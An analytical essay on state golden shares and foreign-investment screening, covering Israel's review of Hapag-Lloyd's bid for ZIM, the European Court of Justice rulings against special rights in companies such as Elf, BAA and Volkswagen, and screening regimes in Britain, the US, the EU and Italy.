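Israel holds a golden share, formally the Special State Share, in the container shipping line ZIM. It lets the state veto a sale and take control of the fleet in an emergency, according to FreshPlaza's *Hapag-Lloyd US$4.2 billion ZIM deal faces Israeli regulatory review*. Germany's Hapag-Lloyd agreed on 16 February 2026 to buy ZIM for $35 a share, or about $4.2 billion. PortNews' *Israeli defence ministry opposes Hapag-Lloyd’s $4.2bn ZIM takeover* reports that this was 58% above the market price three days earlier.

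The buyers planned for ZIM's golden share from the start. An Israeli private equity firm, FIMI, would take 16 ships and the main routes to Israel into a separate company, New ZIM, which would assume ZIM's obligations under the golden share, according to Baird Maritime's *ZIM and Hapag-Lloyd merger binding after shareholder approval*. Shareholders approved the sale on 30 April.

The defence ministry then objected that the plan would not protect Israel's security. The original plan gave New ZIM only three direct services, two to Greece and one to the United States, and the ministry wanted to be sure of routes to the United States and the Far East for importing weapons and equipment. The right to requisition ships is less useful if the company has few ships and no crews, customers or port arrangements on the routes the state needs. FIMI replied that it would meet every condition of the golden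 share and that the deal would make Israel stronger.

Six of the eight government bodies that had to give an opinion on Hapag-Lloyd's bid for ZIM opposed it, according to PortNews' *Hapag-Lloyd gets until 27 September to reshape $4.2bn ZIM bid*. FreshPlaza reports that 11 bodies must approve the deal. The Jerusalem Post's *Hapag-Lloyd plans improvements to $4.2 billion bid for ZIM* reports that ZIM's workers also opposed the sale. The buyers asked for 45 more days to revise their plan and got 30.

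Their revised offer would give the state broader authority over New ZIM, including access to its 16 ships. A private foreign investor would need approval to hold more than 10% of the company, instead of 24%. FIMI promised not to list the company's shares outside Israel, and the buyers promised better links with Asia and the use of Hapag-Lloyd's containers.

The Finance Ministry still opposed the merger on 29 September because it judged that the risks outweighed the benefits (Israel National News, *'Risks outweigh benefits'*, 2026). It was also concerned about Qatar's 12.3% stake in Hapag-Lloyd and Saudi Arabia's 10.2% stake (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel urged by German shipping group to review improved ZIM purchase terms*). gCaptain reported the same day that Hapag-Lloyd had asked the authorities to consider its new terms (*Hapag-Lloyd Urges Israel to Review Improved Offer for Shipping Services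 Company ZIM*, 2026). By 1 October the buyers intended to submit another revised plan (Globes, *Can the ZIM deal be salvaged?*, 2026).

A refusal would be expensive for ZIM's shareholders. Hapag-Lloyd's offer of $4.2 billion, at $35 a share, implies about 120 million shares. The Danish line Maersk had offered $29 and was preparing to step in if the sale fell through, partly because it had no shareholders from countries Israel considers hostile. A sale to Maersk at that price would bring shareholders about $720 million less. If nobody bought ZIM and its shares fell back to their mid-February price, they would be worth about $1.5 billion less than Hapag-Lloyd's offer.

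The negotiations have so far offered Israel stronger rights over a smaller company. The revised plan may be enough if the state would need only ships that it can requisition in a war. But if it would need a working international network, it should be reluctant to accept any plan that transfers most of that network to a foreign owner.

### How many golden shares go unused

Ten resolved cases are few compared with the number of companies in which governments have held special rights. Britain alone held golden shares in 58 companies at some time between 1980 and July 2000. Oxera reports that a European Commission survey found special rights in 141 companies in the European Union in 2004, after many governments had given theirs up.

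Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, also studied 141 companies, though not the same ones. Governments in developed countries had partly or wholly sold these companies on the stock market before 1997. Bortolotti and Faccio identified each company's largest shareholder with at least 10% of the votes, tracing ownership through other companies. If a government controlled 80% of a bank that owned 37% of an airline, they credited the government with 37% of the airline. At Lufthansa in 1996, this method gave German public authorities 50.7% of the votes, compared with 1.77% from direct holdings alone.

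At the end of 2000, governments were the largest shareholder in 42 of the 141 companies, or about 30%. When Bortolotti and Faccio also counted golden shares, they found that governments still controlled 88 companies (62.4%), so control of the other 46 or so depended on golden shares. Golden shares were typical of common-law countries such as Britain, while governments in civil-law countries such as France and Germany tended to keep large stakes. Overall government control did not differ between the two legal traditions.

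This study treats a government as having control if it holds a right to intervene, so an unused golden share counts as much as one that has just stopped a takeover. The study shows that governments kept considerable power after privatisation, but does not measure how often they used it.

R Street, a free-market American think tank, claims that governments with golden shares "consistently intervene". The British record does not support this. R Street's three main examples, Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault, are also weak evidence about golden shares, because the governments held ordinary stakes in those companies. At Renault, the French state spent more than €1 billion on shares to win a vote, which a golden share would have made unnecessary.

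R Street's argument would be better supported if it included informal pressure. EEAG (2007), a report by the European Economic Advisory Group, says that the Italian government pressed Telecom Italia not to sell its mobile phone subsidiary because it was the country's only Italian-owned mobile operator. The government had veto rights over Telecom Italia at the time of Bortolotti and Faccio's study. Managers may comply with a minister who has such rights before the government makes a formal decision, and the pressure may never become public.

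### Why formal vetoes are rare

Before spending money on a bid, bidders usually try to find out whether the government will consent. For example, a buyer might expect to gain £100 million from a takeover but have to spend £20 million on lawyers, bankers and financing before the government decides. It will bid only if it thinks the chance of consent is better than 20%.

A complete absence of vetoes can mean that a golden share is very effective or that it has no effect at all. Suppose ten potential buyers all know how strict the government is. If it always consents, all ten bid and it vetoes none. If it refuses half of all bids, all ten still bid and it vetoes five. If it would refuse nine out of ten, nobody bids, so it again vetoes none.

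Formal vetoes should mostly occur when the two sides misjudge each other. Telefónica may have expected Portugal to give way after a large majority of shareholders voted to sell. The bidders for Cimpor seem to have thought the government was willing to give up its rights, since a brokerage report quoted by Oxera linked their bid to signs that the government would sell its remaining stake.

A veto also has political drawbacks. Shareholders lose a premium that they can calculate exactly, while the benefit to national security is vague and may never become visible. A refusal can annoy the bidder's home government and discourage other foreign investors. Threatening a veto may secure jobs, investment or a better offer, whereas a refusal only preserves the status quo. Ministers therefore have good reasons to prefer a bargain unless the deal is unacceptable on any terms.

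In the European Union, a formal refusal is easier to challenge than informal pressure. The Commission could examine Portugal's decisions on Cimpor because they were official. Stricter legal control may therefore lead governments to use informal pressure, which leaves less evidence for courts and shareholders.

### Telling an effective share from an idle one

The best evidence of a golden share's effect comes from what happens when it expires. The British government's shares in the 12 regional electricity companies lasted until 31 March 1995 and protected a 15% limit on shareholdings. Oxera reports that the first successful bid came in July 1995, and that by February 1997 buyers, seven of them American, had agreed to take over 11 of the 12 companies. The government's shares had evidently been holding back bidders, although ministers had not needed to refuse any.

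The government's golden shares in nine of the ten large water and sewerage companies expired on 1 January 1995. The first bid came two months later, but by the end of 2001 buyers had taken over only five of the ten. Analysts had predicted less interest in water companies because they needed heavy investment and had a stricter regulator. The golden share may have had no effect at some of these companies, since few buyers wanted to take them over anyway. Smaller companies that supplied water but did not treat sewage had no golden shares, and bidders could buy them immediately after privatisation.

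Share prices provide a second test. Oxera used an event study, which subtracts the whole market's movement from that of a company's share price and treats the rest as the effect of the news. The expiry of the golden shares in the electricity companies had no visible effect on the day because investors had known the date for years. The important news had come on 14 December 1994, when the British conglomerate Trafalgar House said it was considering a bid for Northern Electric, to take effect once the golden share had expired. Northern's shares rose 10% more than the market that day, and those of the other 11 companies rose 6.6% more on average. The next day the government said it would not give up its golden shares early, and Northern's price dipped.

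The rise in the other companies' prices is more informative, because nobody had bid for them. Investors now thought bids were likely across the industry. The state's power to set prices mattered more to these shareholders than its power to stop takeovers. Their reaction was even stronger on 7 March 1995, when the electricity regulator said he was considering tighter price controls and the companies' shares fell 16% on average.

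The terms of a deal can also show, before a golden share expires, that it is effective. Holderbank and Secil made their bid conditional on the end of Portugal's special rights, Boeing left out Embraer's defence business, and Hapag-Lloyd found an Israeli partner before it announced its bid for ZIM. Companies would not make such arrangements if they expected the government to leave its rights unused.

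None of these tests works well for a share that has no expiry date and that no bidder has ever challenged, as is the case for most of Britain's remaining defence shares. To show that such a share has prevented takeovers, a researcher would need the government's files on private approaches, or interviews with bankers who had advised clients not to bid.

### What golden shares cost

Oxera also tried to measure the effect on companies' performance. It compared six European companies (Cimpor, Volkswagen, Repsol, KPN, Portugal Telecom and the airport operator BAA) with similar companies over roughly ten years from 1995. Four of the six did worse than the companies they were compared with on at least some measures of operating performance, such as sales per employee. Cimpor and BAA did better on both financial and operating measures.

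| Company | Average return on capital | Comparators |
|---|---|---|
| Cimpor, 1995–2002 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Volkswagen, 1995–2004 | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Repsol, 1995–2004 | 10.3% | 15.7% |

Oxera acknowledges that six cases do not support strong conclusions. Its comparison companies operated in other countries, under different regulators, and some had state shareholders of their own. At Volkswagen, the state of Lower Saxony held about a fifth of the votes and had seats on the supervisory board, so nobody can separate the effect of the company's special rights from that of ordinary public ownership. Oxera also left out consumer prices, service quality and any benefit to national security. The European Commission, which paid for the study, was taking governments to court over these rights at the time, which is a reason to check the report's conclusions against its data. The data are more mixed than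 the report's summary suggests.

The strongest negative result comes from an earlier study, summarised by Oxera, in which Anthony Boardman and Claude Laurin examined 99 companies that governments around the world had sold through share issues between 1980 and 1995. After controlling for size, country, industry and other factors, they found that companies with a golden share had returns 53 to 62 percentage points lower over the first three years than those without one.

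This figure seems too large to be the effect of golden shares alone. Oxera puts the usual takeover premium at 20% to 40%. If a golden share removed a 50% chance of a bid at a 30% premium, the loss would be about 15 percentage points. Investors also knew about the golden share when they bought, so it should have lowered the price they paid instead of their later returns. Boardman and Laurin suggest that uncertainty about how governments would use the shares did lasting damage. Governments may also have kept golden shares in companies that differed in ways the two researchers could not measure.

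There is much stronger evidence that golden shares reduce takeovers than that they make companies less efficient. Cimpor's share price rose 10% more than the market on the day of the bid in 2000, and the government's refusal to allow the bid prevented shareholders from selling at the offer price. But a bidder may pay a premium because it can run a company better, because it expects to raise prices or because it has overestimated the company's value. Blocking the bid would harm the economy as well as the shareholders only in the first case.

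If investors take a golden share into account when a government first sells a company, they pay less for the company, and taxpayers bear the cost. Shareholders who buy later lose money when the government is stricter than they expected. A government can reduce these later losses by publishing the reasons for which it would refuse consent and then keeping to them. But it may later want to refuse a deal for a reason it did not list.

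## European court rulings against golden shares

The European Court of Justice can rule against a golden share even if the government has never used it. Belgium had never exercised its special rights over two gas companies when the European Commission, the EU's executive, sued it in December 1999. The EU treaties forbid restrictions on the movement of capital among member states and between them and other countries. To enforce this rule, the Commission writes to the government and sets a deadline for a reply, typically two months. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission asks the Court to declare a breach. The Court does not cancel the share itself, so the government must do so. If it delays, the Commission can go back to court and ask for fines.

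### The four questions

The judges ask four questions in order:

1. Does the state's right restrict the movement of capital? It can do so even if it treats local and foreign investors alike. It is enough that the right could put investors from other member states off buying shares.
2. Is the restriction the state's doing? Private owners may create shares with unusual rights under ordinary company law, and these cases do not concern them.
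3. Does it serve a legitimate aim? Public security qualifies, if there is a genuine and serious threat, and so do some other public interests, such as postal deliveries to every address. A government's financial interests do not.
4. Is it proportionate? The right must be suitable for its aim and go no further than it must.

Most governments lost on proportionality. The test is stricter when investors or companies need a minister's approval in advance. The government must base its decisions on objective criteria that the companies know beforehand, and anyone affected must be able to go to court. Milder means, such as having investors declare their purchases afterwards, must also be insufficient to achieve the government's aim.

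### Elf Aquitaine

France created its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine by decree in December 1993. Anyone who wanted to exceed 10%, 20% or a third of the capital or votes needed the economy minister's approval first. The minister could also oppose the sale or pledging of majority stakes in four subsidiaries, among them Elf's companies in Gabon and Congo. The state also had two non-voting representatives on the board, an arrangement the Commission did not challenge.

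In *Commission v France* (2002), the French government told the European Court of Justice that in a serious crisis it could secure oil only by requisitioning Elf's reserves abroad, and that it could do this only if the company's headquarters stayed in France. The judges accepted that a minimum supply of oil is a matter of public security. But the decree that let the government refuse investors gave no reason for refusal beyond protecting "the national interest". An investor who wanted 12% of Elf could not know what would lead to a refusal, and the judges thought that such wide discretion could exclude the free movement of capital altogether.

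The veto over the subsidiaries applied only after the company had made a decision. The court still ruled against it for the same reason, that nothing limited the minister to blocking sales that endangered France's oil supply.

In February 1999 France offered to require approval only where a shareholding might disrupt oil supplies. The Commission found the offer inadequate, and the original decree was still in force when the case came to court. The new wording would have limited the power to a legitimate aim, but investors would still have had to guess which shareholdings the minister considered a threat to supplies.

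### The Belgian gas companies

The European Court of Justice dismissed *Commission v Belgium* on 4 June 2002. The case concerned SNTC, which owned pipelines, and the gas company Distrigaz. Each company had to notify the energy minister before selling or pledging its strategic assets or changing their use, and the minister had 21 days to object.

The minister could also appoint two non-voting representatives to each board. If the representatives thought a board decision contradicted national energy policy, they had four working days to ask him to annul it. Their request suspended the decision. If he did not annul it within eight working days, it became final. A board that had invited both representatives to its meeting would therefore wait at most 12 working days to learn whether its decision stood.

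The judges upheld these rights because they met several conditions:

- They protected energy supplies in a crisis, which is a legitimate aim.
- The company made its own decisions without needing approval, and the minister had to act if he wanted to stop one.
- The minister had to keep to strict deadlines.
- The rights covered only strategic assets, such as pipelines, gas storage and unloading terminals, and management decisions about them.
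- The minister could intervene only if a decision threatened the aims of energy policy.
- He had to give formal reasons, and the courts could review them.

The Commission argued that a veto does not provide any gas, and that Belgium could instead encourage long-term supply contracts or license the companies. The judges replied that the Commission had not shown that these measures would let the government react quickly enough. They also thought that detailed rules for the whole industry might restrict companies more than a veto over specific decisions.

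In some respects, the Belgian decrees were little more precise than the French one. The minister could oppose a sale if he considered that it harmed "the national interest in the energy sector", which left room for judgment. The Belgian government told the Court that the minister had to give reasons, and the Commission did not contradict it. Belgium probably won because of the combination of these limits, so a government that copied only the short deadlines could still lose.

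### Portugal, Spain and BAA

Portugal lost the third case that day. It limited how much of some privatised companies foreigners could own, and the finance minister had to approve any holding above 10%. According to Bower, the Court called the limit on investors from other member states "obviously unlawful". A limit on foreigners alone is therefore much harder to defend than one that applies to everybody.

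In May 2003 the court ruled against both Spain and Britain, in judgments described in the press release *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003). A 1995 Spanish law required government approval for mergers, break-ups and certain sales at five privatised companies. The judges found no public service to protect at the tobacco company Tabacalera or the bank Argentaria. They accepted that protecting oil and electricity supplies and telephone services in a crisis could justify restrictions at Repsol, Endesa and Telefónica, but found the government's discretion too broad. The system's ten-year limit did not make it lawful.

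The judges did not follow the opinion of an advocate general, a member of the Court who gives independent advice before it rules. He had recommended dismissing the case against Spain. According to a European Court of Justice press release, he had argued in 2001 that golden shares did not break EU law if they did not discriminate.

The British case was about the airport operator BAA. BAA needed the government's consent to wind itself up or sell an airport, and nobody could hold more than 15% of the votes. According to Law Gazette's *Golden shares*, Britain argued that different classes of shares are a normal part of company law. But the Airports Act 1986 gave the transport secretary the power to approve or change BAA's articles, according to *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal*, a notice about the case. The Court rejected Britain's argument.

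Britain had deliberately not claimed that the share served any public interest, so the Court did not consider whether it was justified. A special share that covered only the sale of an airport and, like Belgium's, came with deadlines, a duty to give reasons and judicial review might have survived, but none was tested.

### The Dutch telephone and postal companies

The Dutch case more firmly ruled out using company law to shield golden shares from EU rules on the free movement of capital. When the Netherlands sold part of its post and telephone company in 1994 and 1995, it wrote a golden share into the company's articles of association. After the company split into KPN, for telecoms, and TPG, for post, the state held a golden share in each. Both companies needed the state's approval for mergers, new shares, some dividends, and investments that would reduce their equity below a set share of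 their resources.

In *Commission v Netherlands* (2006), the Dutch government argued that its special shares in privatised companies were not state measures, because Dutch law lets any company create such shares. The European Court of Justice ruled that they were state measures, despite their ordinary legal form, because the state had decided to keep powers for itself while privatising the companies.

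The Netherlands gave no public-interest reason for its golden share in KPN, so the Court ruled against that share. The government defended its golden share in TPG as a way to protect the universal postal service, which the Court accepted as a legitimate aim. But the Court ruled against this share too, because the state's rights extended beyond TPG's postal service, no precise criteria governed their use, and the state did not have to give reasons, so a court could not effectively review a refusal.

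The Dutch state had promised the companies not to use its shares to protect them from hostile takeovers. It had also agreed to use the KPN share only when its interests as a major shareholder required it. Neither promise helped it in court, and the one about KPN may even have weakened its case, because it described a financial interest rather than a public one.

### The Volkswagen Act

The German parliament passed the Volkswagen Act in 1960, when it privatised the carmaker. The Commission challenged three of the Act's rules. The first capped each shareholder's votes at 20% of the total, however many shares it owned. The second required more than 80% of the shares represented at a meeting to approve important resolutions, whereas ordinary company law requires 75%. The third let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as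 it owned any shares.

Lower Saxony held about 20% of the votes, which gave it a veto. If every shareholder voted and only Lower Saxony opposed a resolution, support would reach about 80%, enough to pass under the ordinary rule but not under the Act. No shareholder could outvote Lower Saxony by buying more shares. The carmaker Porsche owned 30.9% of Volkswagen's shares in March 2007 but could cast no more votes than Lower Saxony.

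Germany lost its case over the Volkswagen Law in October 2007. In a press release, *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007), the Court said that the voting cap and the 80% majority rule could each, on its own, help or harm any shareholder. Together, they gave the public shareholders more influence than their investment would normally give them, as did the reserved board seats. Germany argued that the law protected workers, small shareholders and jobs, but it could not explain why this required a permanent privileged position for public authorities. Workers already had their own representatives on the supervisory board.

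Germany then repealed the cap and the right to appoint directors but kept the 80% rule. Ganza explains that Germany reasoned that if two rules broke the treaty only in combination, removing one was enough. The Commission disagreed and sent a formal notice on 4 June 2008, according to EUbusiness. It later returned to court and asked for a lump sum plus a fine of about $365,000 for each day Germany took to amend the Act after the ruling, according to Courthouse News.

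Germany won the Volkswagen case in October 2013. Hamilton (2013) reports that the judges read the 2007 judgment as condemning the 80% rule only in combination with the cap. They also refused to consider whether Germany should have made Volkswagen change its own articles, which contained equivalent rules. According to Agence Europe, the advocate general had pointed out that the case concerned only whether Germany had obeyed the 2007 judgment. The Court has therefore not decided whether a 20% blocking minority is lawful on its own, and Lower Saxony can still block major changes.

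Lower Saxony also regained its right to appoint two members of Volkswagen's supervisory board. Shareholders added the right to the company's articles in December 2009, and the state keeps it as long as it holds at least 15% of the voting shares. A right approved by shareholders is easier to defend as ordinary company law than one created by a statute written for a single company.

### Portugal again, and Greece

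The Court ruled on Portugal Telecom's golden shares in July 2010, just after the government had used them to veto the sale of the company's stake in Vivo. Portugal said it needed the shares to keep the telephone network running during a crisis, a war or a terrorist attack. The judges accepted this aim but found that Portugal had not explained how the shares would help achieve it. A government that cites a legitimate aim must therefore also show how its powers serve that aim.

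The judgment on the electricity company EDP followed in November 2010. EDP's articles limited every shareholder except the state to 5% of the votes. Portugal cited the security of energy supply and the treaty's exception for companies that provide public services, but the Court rejected both arguments. In November 2011 the Court ruled against Portugal's special rights at the oil and gas company Galp, which included appointing the chairman. Portugal had abolished them by then, but the Court judges the law as it stood when the Commission's deadline passed.

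Greece used a 2008 law instead of golden shares. The law required any investor other than the state to get approval before acquiring 20% of the votes in companies that ran important infrastructure. It also let the minister review decisions such as mergers after the company had made them, which looked more like the Belgian system. In November 2012 the Court rejected both powers because the law did not define precisely enough when the minister could use them. The Court decided the case under freedom of establishment, the right to set up or control a business in another member state, because the law concerned holdings large enough to give control.

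### Why defence shares survived

The EU treaties make an exception for the arms industry, now in Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A member state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests connected with the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. The exception covers only the military products on a list drawn up in 1958, and the measures must not harm competition in products that are not specifically military.

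Without this exception, the British golden shares in defence companies would have been very vulnerable to legal challenge. The 15% limit in Rolls-Royce's articles applies only to foreigners, as Portugal's unlawful limit did. But after the 2003 judgments Davies saw "little chance" that the Commission would pursue defence companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, and the Commission never took a case about them to the Court.

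The exception might not have protected everything in those articles. Rolls-Royce's limit on foreign shareholders covers the whole company, including its airliner engines, and the Commission could have argued that Britain should protect only the military business. The Court has also refused to let governments invoke defence without evidence. In 1999 it ruled against Spain for exempting arms imports from VAT, because Spain had not shown that its security required the exemption. The question no longer matters for the British shares because Britain has left the EU.

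### Must a government have deterred anyone?

The Netherlands told the Court that its special shares had not discouraged investment. They limited what KPN and TPG could do, not who could buy shares in them, and the government thought any effect on investors too uncertain to count. Germany made a similar argument about Volkswagen, whose shares were among the most traded in Europe and had many foreign owners. The Commission did not have to identify a deterred investor in either case.

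The European Court of Justice held that the risk of the state blocking a decision that was good for the company was enough to count against a golden share, because that risk could lower the share price and put off investors. The state's power also reduced the influence that a large shareholder could expect from its investment. In the German case, the court added that heavy trading in Volkswagen's shares was irrelevant because the Volkswagen Act discouraged investors who wanted a say in running the company, not those who only wanted to own some shares.

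Some evidence supports the critics. BAA's shares gained less than 2% when the Court ruled against its golden share, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. If the golden share had been keeping many bidders away, investors should have reacted more strongly. However, an advocate general had recommended that result three months earlier, so some of the effect was probably already in the price. In 2006 a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA, a purchase that the 15% limit would have prevented.

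The reply is convincing for limits on shareholdings. Bidders who stay away leave no record, as happened with the British regional electricity companies, so requiring the Commission to name a deterred investor would give the most protection to governments with the strictest limits. The reply is less convincing for vetoes over management decisions, like the Dutch ones. The judges assumed that investors would mind these vetoes and cited no data, although Portugal's veto of the Vivo sale later showed that the risk was real.

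Because the Court has lowered the bar for finding a restriction, governments must justify almost any special right. *Turn of the Tide*, a commentary on the 2002 judgments, concludes that the Court had severely reduced governments' power to regulate markets independently. A government with a good reason can still keep a veto if it accepts limits like Belgium's. The Court has never objected to states owning ordinary shares with ordinary votes.

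### How governments changed their laws

The Financial Times summed up the 2003 judgments as "Let go", but governments often let go slowly or only in part.

| Country | Judgment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| France | Elf, 2002 | Complied, and the Commission closed the case in May 2003 |
| Spain | Five companies, 2003 | Gave way in 2005 |
| Britain | BAA, 2003 | Redeemed the share that October, but the limit on shareholdings stayed in the articles until July 2004 |
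| Netherlands | KPN and TPG, 2006 | Sped up talks on cancelling the share in TPG, by then called TNT |
| Germany | Volkswagen, 2007 | Repealed two of the three rules |
| Portugal | Portugal Telecom, 2010 | Abolished its golden shares in three companies in July 2011 |

Agence Europe's *New infringement procedure against Portugal (foreign investments)* (2003) reported the end of the French case, and European Sources Online's *EU court says TNT ‘golden shares’ illegal* (2006) reported the Dutch talks. *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal* reports that the British government thought it had done enough by redeeming its BAA share, but the Commission sent a formal notice in January 2004 because BAA's articles of association still contained the 15% limit and the approval requirements. BAA's shareholders then had to vote to change the articles.

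IR Impact's *EU and Germany square up over ‘VW law’* (2011) reports that Portugal gave up the three golden shares as a condition of its €78 billion bailout. The Court's rulings had not achieved this, though the Commission had been pressing Portugal to change its privatisation rules since the 2002 judgment.

Some governments replaced rights over particular companies with laws covering whole industries. Italy's 2012 "golden power" law lets the government block or attach conditions to deals in strategic sectors. Such laws must still pass the Court's test, and Hungary lost a case in 2023 over a foreign takeover it had blocked.

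## Investment screening in place of ownership

Investment screening lets a government veto a takeover without holding a share in the company, because the law requires the buyer to ask the government's permission. Officials review acquisitions in sensitive industries, and a minister can clear them, attach conditions or block them. The law covers every company in the industries it lists, including those the state never owned.

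### A British case

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 came into force in January 2022, but it let ministers review deals made since November 2020. One of its best-known cases is Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, held 14% of the factory and bought the rest in July 2021. In May 2022 the business secretary called in the deal for a full security review.

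Today the buyer would have to notify the government first. The Act lists 17 sensitive areas, including defence, computing hardware and AI, and a buyer needs approval to pass 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a company active in one of them. According to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*, a deal completed without approval is void, and the rule applies even to small start-ups because it has no minimum turnover. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) explains that the government plans to drop "off-the-shelf" AI from the list and concentrate on companies that develop or modify advanced AI.

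Officials have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in. After calling it in, they have another 30 working days and can add 45 more, so a difficult case can last about five months, or longer if the buyer agrees. Nexperia waited nearly six months.

On 16 November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. It said that Nexperia might bring back work on compound semiconductors, a specialised type of chip, in a way that undermined British capabilities, and that the site might give Nexperia access to the know-how of neighbouring companies. These were concerns about the future, and the government did not accuse Nexperia of doing anything wrong.

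The UK government can issue a final order to impose conditions on a deal, prohibit it or unwind it if it has already happened. It must publish a notice of each final order but need not publish anything about a deal before then, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022).

Nexperia applied for judicial review, but it sold the factory to the American company Vishay for $177 million before any ruling. The first judgment on a final order came in November 2024, when the High Court rejected a claim by LetterOne, an investment company founded by Russian billionaires. The government had made LetterOne sell Upp, a regional broadband provider, and the company argued that the order was unfair and disproportionate and that it deserved compensation. Judges check that the minister followed a fair procedure and stayed within the law, but they largely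 leave it to the government to assess the security risk.

### How often Britain intervenes

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026 and finished its initial review of 1,220. The four-year figures in the table come from Mondaq's *More Screenings, But Fewer Interventions*.

| Year (April to March) | Notified deals reviewed | Deals called in, including unnotified ones | Called-in deals that the parties abandoned | Final orders |
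|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 766 | 65 | 11 | 15 |
| 2023/24 | 847 | 41 | 10 | 5 |
| 2024/25 | 1,079 | 56 | 5 | 17 |
| 2025/26 | 1,220 | 60 | 4 | 9 |

Eight of the nine final orders in 2025/26 allowed deals with conditions, and one blocked a deal. Typical conditions include information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data, according to the law firm Katten. If the four abandoned deals count as interventions, the government intervened in about 1% of the deals it looked at, compared with 3.4% in 2022/23.

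Part of the fall may reflect a change in who applies. Buyers who expect a refusal stay away, as they do when a company has a golden share, and so do not appear in annual reports. But notifications have risen much faster than call-ins, so the law also seems to be catching more harmless deals. Buyers linked to China still receive the most attention. They accounted for about a third of call-ins and final orders, though Mondaq puts them in a residual group that made less than 13% of accepted notifications.

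The Act does not define national security, so investors have to guess how a new government will understand it. According to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary of September 2026, the uncertainty is about which capabilities ministers will decide Britain must control.

### CFIUS and directors with security clearance

CFIUS, the American committee that reviewed Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, deals only with foreign buyers. Notice is voluntary for most deals, but a 2018 law made it compulsory for some, mainly those that involve critical technologies or foreign governments. The committee has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, and then the president has 15 days to decide. A buyer that does not notify the committee may later have to sell. The Chinese company Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without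 the committee's approval and had to sell it four years later.

The committee usually prefers a mitigation agreement to a ban. Such a contract may restrict access to the company's data, keep production in the country or require an outside monitor. It works only if the company complies and the government detects breaches. In 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million fine on the telephone company T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data.

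The Defense Department has stricter rules for foreign-owned contractors that do classified work. A contractor can lose its clearance if a foreign owner could influence how it does that work. To keep the clearance, the contractor signs an agreement that changes its board. The type of agreement depends on how much power the foreign owner has and how secret the work is.

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner may put some of its own people on the board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The government must approve the outside directors, who are American citizens with security clearance and no previous ties to the company or its owner. They sit on a security committee that decides which information the owner may see. BAE Systems, which must have a British majority on its main board, runs its American business through a subsidiary with such an agreement.

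A proxy agreement goes further by giving the foreign owner's votes to Americans with security clearances, who run the company without the owner. The owner still receives the profits and, somewhat like the holder of a golden share, keeps a say over a short list of decisions, such as a merger, a sale of the business or its dissolution.

These directors face less of a conflict of loyalty than the Commerce Department lawyer on U.S. Steel's board, because the company itself has promised to protect classified information. A director who enforces that promise is also protecting the company's contracts. But the arrangement depends on the government being an important customer, since a foreign-owned company that wants no classified work has no reason to accept it.

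### Xella and the new EU regulation

EU countries that screen investments must also respect the free movement rules that the Court of Justice used against golden shares. Xella, a Hungarian maker of building materials, wanted to buy a company that quarried gravel, sand and clay. Xella belonged to a German company, whose ultimate owner was outside the EU. A Hungarian minister blocked the purchase to protect local supplies of building materials.

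In July 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for blocking Xella's purchase of a quarry company. The buyer was itself an EU company, so it could rely on the freedom to set up or acquire businesses, and the EU's 2019 screening regulation did not normally apply. Hungary therefore had to show a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The quarry company produced about half a percent of the country's gravel, sand and clay, and Xella already bought about 90% of its output. The judges did not consider a regional gravel shortage comparable to a threat to oil or electricity supplies.

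The EU has since replaced the 2019 regulation. The European Parliament approved the new one by 508 votes to 64 on 19 May 2026, according to its *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 8 June. The regulation entered into force in July but applies only from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

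From then on, every member state must have a screening system that covers at least a common list of sectors. The list includes energy, transport, financial services, critical raw materials, electoral infrastructure and sensitive technologies such as AI, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026). The regulation also covers EU companies under foreign control, which closes part of the gap that Xella used. A government that blocks such a buyer will still have to justify the decision under the EU treaties.

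The regulation leaves decisions to national governments and gives Brussels no veto. In *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, A&O Shearman expects substantial differences between the national systems to remain. If one country clears a buyer that another considers dangerous, the second can object but cannot stop the deal. For a group of states that wants joint control over a company, the regulation offers little more than a way to share information.

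### Italy's golden power and Pirelli

In 2012, after the European rulings against its golden shares, Italy adopted a law that is closer to a golden share than ordinary screening is. The government can impose conditions on share purchases and can also veto certain board or shareholder resolutions, such as a merger, a transfer of the head office abroad or a change in the company's purpose. The company must notify the government before carrying out such a resolution, and the government normally has 45 days to respond. The law first covered defence, energy, transport and communications, and later expanded to banking, health, AI and other fields.

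The tyre maker Pirelli shows how far these powers can reach into a company. The Chinese state-owned group Sinochem owned 37% of Pirelli, and the next largest shareholder was Camfin, the holding company of Marco Tronchetti Provera, who had run Pirelli since the 1990s. In 2023 Sinochem and Camfin wanted to renew their shareholders' agreement, and they notified the government although Sinochem was not buying more shares.

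The government decided in June that sensors in Pirelli's tyres, which can collect data about vehicles and roads, were a strategic technology. It gave Camfin the right to nominate the chief executive and required four-fifths of the board, or 12 of its 15 directors, to approve certain strategic decisions. Sinochem could not nominate that many directors. It also had to stay out of Pirelli's management and could not give the company instructions.

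Italy took no shares or board seat, but it moved power from the largest shareholder to a smaller one it trusted more. The government could argue that this was milder than forcing Sinochem to sell, and the sensors do raise a real question about data. But the conditions covered the management of the whole company, most of whose business was ordinary tyres, and they strengthened Tronchetti Provera's hold on it though his stake was much smaller than Sinochem's.

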